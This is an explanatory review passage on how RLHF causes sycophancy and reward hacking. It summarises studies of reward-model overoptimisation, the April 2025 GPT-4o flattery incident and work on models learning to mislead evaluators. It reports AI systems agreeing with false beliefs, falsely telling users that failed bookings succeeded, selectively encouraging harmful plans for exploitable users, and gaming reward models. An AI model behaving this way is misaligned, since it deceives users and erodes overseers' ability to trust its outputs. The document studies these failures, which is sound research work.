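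A preference for agreement can affect almost any question, whereas a misconception about the Great Wall of China affects only a few. This is because the reward model may learn to treat agreement as a general feature of good answers and reward it even on topics that no rater has judged. Optimisation then amplifies the preference. Suppose a model initially agrees with users' false beliefs 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, and the best policy agrees 94% of the time.

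### What the preference data rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. All five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, adapted their answers to the user. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users challenged Claude 1.3, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

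All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but so had nearly every other assistant of the time, so this alone doesn't show that feedback was the cause. The researchers therefore looked at what raters had chosen. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted

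P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight that raters seem to give the feature is α. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score based on named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features capture most of what a reward model can learn from these data.

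Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' preferences, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of a preference by more than about six percentage points. The analysis doesn't separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones.

A second experiment did set agreement against truth. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 persuasive defences of each, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right". That figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction explains nothing. The reward model usually scored corrections with an explanation above the sycophantic answers,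 but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not allowed to look anything up and were not the users who held the beliefs, so their choices measure how well outsiders recognise a persuasive falsehood. That depends more on knowing the facts than on wanting to hear agreement.

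Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, a simple form of optimisation, a model writes N answers and the one with the highest score is kept. With N up to 32, using the Claude 2 reward model to score answers made them less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. Sycophancy fell further when the same reward model scored answers after a request to value truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because users liked it. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

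### When training raises sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases agreement and when it reduces it. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let M(agree) be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how likely the starting model is to give each one, and define M(correct) in the same way. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives

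odds of agreement after training = odds before training × M(agree) / M(correct)

So training raises sycophancy exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). If optimisation is light (large β), comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. Under heavier optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. In a case adapted from the paper, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, and with β = 10 its odds rise by about 4%. With β = 1 they fall to about a sixth of their starting value, because the policy shifts towards the high-scoring corrections. The effect on sycophancy can therefore change direction during training, which may be one reason for the mixed results with Claude 2.

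If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for corrections equals the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction, where p is the rate at which raters prefer the agreeing answer. This gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

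The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can favour either side of a dispute. A developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions where the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models were fairly small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers also came from a model with different instructions, so part of the gap in scores may reflect a preference for the encouraging tone of those answers.

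The correction they propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β · ln(M(agree) / M(correct))

or zero if this is negative. In the example where training raised agreement from 20% to 94%, λ is 0.41, and the corrected policy still agrees 20% of the time. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

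The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement by hint or omission, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors. Developers must also know which beliefs are false, and the raters often lacked that knowledge. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

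### Courtesy, preference and error

Some agreement is appropriate. A model should confirm a true claim, and a user who asks for a poem in a favourite style has not made a mistake. Tests of sycophancy don't always distinguish this kind of agreement from agreement with an error. One prompt in Shapira and colleagues' data asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a factual error.

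In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to judge first whether the user's claim is valid, invalid, contested or impossible to check, and then whether the answer should have challenged it. The model matched people's verdicts on about 92% of 398 test cases. The researchers applied this method to three collections of human choices. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

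| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery, and it suggests that the feature found in 2023 was partly harmless. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, agreement and accuracy usually go together, so a reward model could still learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. They did not train models on these data to test this.

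AI raters can pick up a similar bias from their instructions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a grading guide for supportiveness, the guide rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small model on guides for 20 values chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. Guides that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for guides that emphasised its opposite. For randomly chosen values, emphasising the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

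### Paid raters and users

The largest figure in the table comes from real users, who clearly preferred the answer that took their side when they made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the other answer. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but there are good reasons to expect such a difference between users and annotators.

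Developers can tell paid raters to put accuracy first and check their work. A user who presses a thumbs-up button has no instructions and is usually reacting to whether the answer was pleasing or useful. The user also has a stake in the answer, particularly when it concerns a quarrel or a personal decision, and rates it before knowing its consequences.

A policy can also learn more about users than about raters. Normally a model has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. A user's messages reveal their opinions and weaknesses, and a chatbot with memory may also have a record of earlier conversations. This difference is smaller when paid raters judge conversations they conducted themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who write their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward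 models than independent raters do, because they would share the misconceptions in those prompts. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

User feedback is still attractive. It costs nothing, it comes from real use, and a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Over the weekend it became clear that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

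OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

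OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release looked good, but none of those that governed releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

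The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured their approval, which is much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. The testers' impressions were statistically weaker evidence, but the testers were judging the model against a written account of how it should behave.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' judgements more weight, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. That last change addresses ratings given too early, but users may stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

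### Behaviour aimed at the users who reward it

The GPT-4o update affected everyone who used it, so people noticed the problem within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a case that would be harder to notice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The settings included political questions, travel bookings and conversations with someone seeking emotional support.

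The model learned to give harmful answers within a few rounds of training when all the simulated users rewarded them. In the booking setting, users could not see that a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them that it had succeeded. In the support setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement of harmful plans. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, since a policy that can tell users apart earns the most reward by treating them differently. It continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

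Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference for the model trained with 2% of such users. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to help remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all.

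Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users and decided in advance what those users would reward. The results therefore show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. In one setting, users who took harmful advice were pleased with the outcome and rated later answers more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. Background details generated to suggest a gullible or dependent user could also make the targets easy to spot, although the effect persisted without the explicit hints. The researchers did not test real users because of cost and ethical problems.

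*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar result with a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and training rewarded agreement only with those who trusted AI uncritically. The model learned to agree with trusting users and correct sceptical ones, but its written reasoning rarely included why it treated them differently. Here too the researchers chose the reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are.

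### Sycophancy in current models

Recent measurements vary widely between models and tests. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models claims that called for a challenge or a qualification, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Putting a short user profile before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and a mismatched profile had little effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests models on multimodal questions, and its rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 0.9% to 76.4% depending on the test. A single sycophancy score for a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions.

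*CheatBench* (2026) asks models for the probability of future events, with and without a hint of what the user believes. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their estimates 1% to 7% of the available distance towards the user's view when the user expected the event, and 22% to 34% when the user doubted it. A DeepSeek model moved about halfway in both cases. Newer models still show some sycophancy, though a user's doubts may sometimes justify caution.

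Commercial pressure has not obviously made the problem worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. In an experiment with 1,500 people, users found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was told to be more sycophantic than usual. Even the ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for what users were already inclined to do, yet its advice brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. Most of the tasks were standard economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, but users may want more agreement when they ask about their relationships or their own work.

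Researchers also disagree about how much of the sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three open models, using three tests. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after preference training was in OLMo 3, whose rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

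This is good evidence that human preferences aren't the only or even the main source of sycophancy in every model, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause in general. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used direct preference methods, not reinforcement learning on a reward model or on users' thumbs-up ratings. The example answers may also have come from chatbots that had already learned from human feedback. When preference training leaves existing sycophancy in place, the preferences evidently didn't penalise it enough to remove it.

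## How policies exploit the reward model itself

Even when raters see everything, know the facts and judge fairly, a policy can learn behaviour they would reject. The policy is trained to maximise the reward model's predictions, and that model is trained on raters' labels for only a small sample of what a policy might do. Outside that sample the reward model has to extrapolate, and optimisation pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

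### Endless rallies in Pong

The Pong policy that learned to rally forever instead of winning points is a clear example because no rater made a mistake. For this test, Christiano and colleagues replaced human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, but it labelled clips only from the beginning of training.

According to Christiano and colleagues, a reward model trained on early labels captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of winning a point. An untrained policy misses almost every ball, so early clips differ mainly in whether it loses a point. The reward model learns from these labels that losing points is bad, but the labels include few examples of winning one. A policy that returns every ball therefore gets close to the highest score this reward model can give.

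Labels collected during training can supply the missing part because the clips change with the policy. A policy that can rally will sometimes win a point by luck, and the rater will prefer that clip to an ordinary rally. Christiano and colleagues normally spread their labels over training for this reason. In the robot tasks, they took a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and collected the rest at a gradually falling rate during training.

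### How the gold score rises and then falls

Overoptimisation means optimising a training reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Measuring it with human raters is expensive because detecting small changes in quality takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from Ouyang and colleagues' work on chatbots, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the gold score.

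One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" In best-of-n sampling, a small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, scoring it 0.23, while the gold model scored it 0.48. The small model picked an answer about a tornado from 100, scoring it 0.90, while the gold model scored it −0.34. The small model picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person.

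Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Setting the slope of the first curve to zero gives a peak at d = a / (2b), where the gold score is a² / (4b). With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

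| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the peak is at a d of about 7.4, where the divergence is about 55 and the gold score about 1.5. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation pressure. The small model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only this score won't notice the gold score falling.

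Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held at n = 60,000. This test makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were in.

Larger reward models did better. As their size grew, b shrank smoothly, and in reinforcement learning a hardly changed. In the best-of-n formula, halving b doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A larger policy started better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

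Random noise in the reward model's scores can't explain the decline on its own. Suppose the score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Picking high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and for luck, so the gold score still rises, but only half as much as the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the labelled examples, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond any length in those examples.

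The experiment leaves out mistakes by raters, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention the simulated claw as an example of what their curves don't cover.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also appears when quality is measured by correct answers rather than by a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rises with n and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, including best-of-n.

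Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits results from direct preference optimisation and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic.

Later evidence gives less support to the link between a reward model's accuracy and its robustness to optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on unseen comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better, some after reasoning in writing and others at once. A larger judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit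 votes, supplied the gold verdicts. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating.

With judges and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the other judge peaked at 961. The ratings work like chess ratings, with the gold judge deciding each game. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a reward model by test accuracy alone,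 since the test contains none of the answers a policy will produce after optimisation.

### Why an imperfect reward always leaves room for gaming

Skalse and colleagues address a more basic question: whether any imperfect reward is completely safe to optimise. Two reward functions, with averages J₁ and J₂, are hackable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

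If policies may act at random, only trivial pairs are unhackable: one function is constant, or both rank all policies in the same order.

Randomness matters because it allows policies to be mixed. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy must be best under both, and some policy worst under both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, J₁ and J₂ each rise in a straight line from their lowest value to their highest. For any other policy π, one value of λ gives a mixture that matches π on J₁, and some value gives a mixture that matches it on J₂. If the two values differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than π on one reward and worse on the other, which makes the rewards hackable. The values must therefore agree for every policy, so J₁ and J₂ rank all policies identically.

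This version covers policies that randomize only once, at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomize at every step. A policy's average reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. If two functions have different directions, some small change to the policy raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other.

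Their cleaning robot example shows how randomness can make a reward hackable. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the reward covers only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, this reward is unhackable, because omitting the kitchen hides at most one room's worth of value, which is never enough to reverse a ranking. That changes if the robot can decide by coin toss. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 points but is worth 1.5, so the policy that is worse for the owner gets the higher reward.

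The theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, so it still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. A limit on KL divergence also leaves such room, so it can keep the loss small but can't rule out a loss.

For any true reward and any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable stand-in exists, but a particular reward model may not be one. For example, best-of-n with n from 1 to 1,000 gives at most 1,000 policies, yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score could fall while the small model's score rose. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone uses it.

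### Length, formatting and confidence

Reward models disagree with raters fairly often, even on examples they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small public reward model on HH-RLHF, which was part of its training data. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that raters had rejected. Rater error may explain some of these disagreements. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with the raters both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times.

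The reward model's most dangerous errors are tied to features that the policy can easily change, and length is the best-known example. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which answers grew longer throughout training, padded with repetition and empty phrases, and the added length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

Language models that judge answers can also favor certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, so an unbiased judge should choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases and the one with emojis in 86.75%. One public reward model, ArmoRM, preferred bold text 98% of the time but was almost neutral about lists. People had some of these preferences too, though usually more weakly than GPT-4, and they did not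 share its preference for emojis and links. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 39% of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 32% of rejected ones.

Very few labels can create a bias toward lists. When the researchers removed every example with lists from a training set, the reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. Adding examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Adding a list is much easier for a policy than improving the content, so even a small bias can have a large effect on what the policy learns.

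Developers have worked on length bias for years and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current rankings. Each model had to score a correct solution to a GSM8K problem above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was about 170 words long and when it was padded to about 480. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers also measured how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

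| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

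The older reward model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones at ordinary length and scored the longer text higher. The newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised length so heavily that they more often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. With few exceptions, they also scored a wrong answer higher when it sounded certain than when it sounded unsure. Raters often make the same mistake when they don't know the facts, so part of this bias may accurately reflect theirs. But a rater who knows the answer would choose a hesitant correct answer over a confident wrong one, and the models often did not.

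Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores were weakly linked to the writing style of particular language models, and that the reward models tended to reward agreement with a user's wrong suggestion.

### High scores for gibberish

Reward models can make much larger errors on text that no rater would accept. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless strings of word fragments that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test, scored above good answers. The model gave reference answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 an average of 17.5 points, while two sets of gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. All 800 strings in the higher-scoring set scored above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

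Random strings averaged −3.4, so unfamiliar text does not score well by default. The researchers had to search for the high-scoring text. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such text, but the finding shows that a good test result is weak evidence of how a reward model will score unusual text.

### What the usual defences achieve

The KL penalty protects best against outputs that the starting model almost never produces. The gibberish scored about 26 points more than a good answer, so with β = 1 the exact solution of the training objective multiplies its odds by roughly 260 billion. Gibberish would become common only if the starting model already produced it more than about once in 260 billion answers, though a weaker penalty lowers that threshold very quickly. Padding is much easier to amplify. If the starting model pads one answer in ten, an advantage of 2.2 points raises that share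 to half at β = 1.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is useful, but developers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a way to find the best amount of optimisation for methods that select among finished answers, and reports better results with little extra computation.

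Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that they will not share errors. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three. A more cautious version uses the lowest score, so an answer must score well on every model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, note that an earlier study found only limited improvements from ensembles. Fein and colleagues' results suggest one reason. All five models penalised doubt, so averaging them would leave that bias in place. Biases related to padding might partly cancel out, since padding raised accuracy by 34 points in one model and lowered it by as much as 25 in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a related defence for best-of-n that lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers before picking one.

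Developers can also correct a specific bias. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated padded answers from ordinary ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for doubt in all five models. The length correction barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

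Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model chose lists 68.5% of the time before developers retrained it to reduce other biases, and 84% afterwards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general risk, since optimisation that can no longer exploit length may instead exploit a related feature such as confidence. It also cites an experiment in which two length corrections weakened the link between length and score, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not stop overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

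Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the answers that the current policy gives. Gao and colleagues calculated what to expect if developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, the gold score rises by

b · d · ln k

With the invented constants from the reinforcement learning example, two rounds raise the gold score by about 1.0, three by 1.6 and four by 2.0, so each further round helps less.

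Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with small language models and a gold model as the rater. Reward models became more robust from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Keeping all earlier labels worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original model was also safer, because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. Of these defences, fresh labels have the best evidence, though human raters would be slower and less consistent than a gold model.

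### Why people can notice this failure

These failures don't show up in the reward model's score, but a person can recognise them by looking at the output, without special knowledge or a second camera. Anyone who watches the Pong policy for a minute can see that neither side is scoring. A reader of the tornado answer can tell that a tornado doesn't hold water, and gibberish is obvious at a glance.

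Milder shortcuts are harder to find. A single padded answer can look thorough, and the padding may become clear only when someone compares answers from before and after training or counts their words. A confident false answer can fool both the reward model and the person checking it. In most other cases, regularly showing raters the policy's newest and highest-scoring outputs should reveal the problem, although it would not have exposed the grasping claw.

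## Tests of whether feedback training makes models better at misleading people

People can usually spot a policy that has exploited only the reward model, because its output looks wrong to them. The problem is more serious if feedback training teaches a policy to give wrong answers that people accept. A test for this needs questions with known answers and people to judge the policy's answers before and after training. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), training made the models' wrong answers more convincing and barely improved accuracy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026), and the two groups disagree about how much of the result still holds.

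### Sophistry that nobody intended

Wen and colleagues looked for "unintended sophistry", in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, although its developers did nothing to encourage this. In intended sophistry, researchers deliberately cause the deception through the prompt, the training examples or the reward. For instance, Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to deceive, then had people judge its misleading answers. Another team built "sleeper agents", models that write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Such work shows that models can mislead people, but not that ordinary training makes them do so.

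Methods that detect deliberately trained deception may not detect misleading outputs that arise from feedback training. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored 99.3% at picking out a sleeper agent's flawed programs, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own feedback-trained model, and it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model had no internal information about which of its outputs were wrong. In that case it was mistaken and persuasive, but not deceptive in the ordinary sense.

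### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Wen and colleagues cut the four possible answers to each question down to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests.

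The policies had 7 billion parameters each and started from Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first learned to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning then used one of three training rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, which had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments;
- a general reward model for reading, which had learned from 38,716 choices between chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena;
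- a fixed rule for programming, which gave 1 point if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a rule designed to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

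For the main experiment, 35 people from the freelance site Upwork judged answers to reading questions and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. Everyone could consult the passage or the problem, but most people need about 15 minutes to read a 3,700-word passage, so the reading evaluators could only skim or search.

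### How many wrong answers people accepted

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, so the two rates cover the same questions.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
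|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
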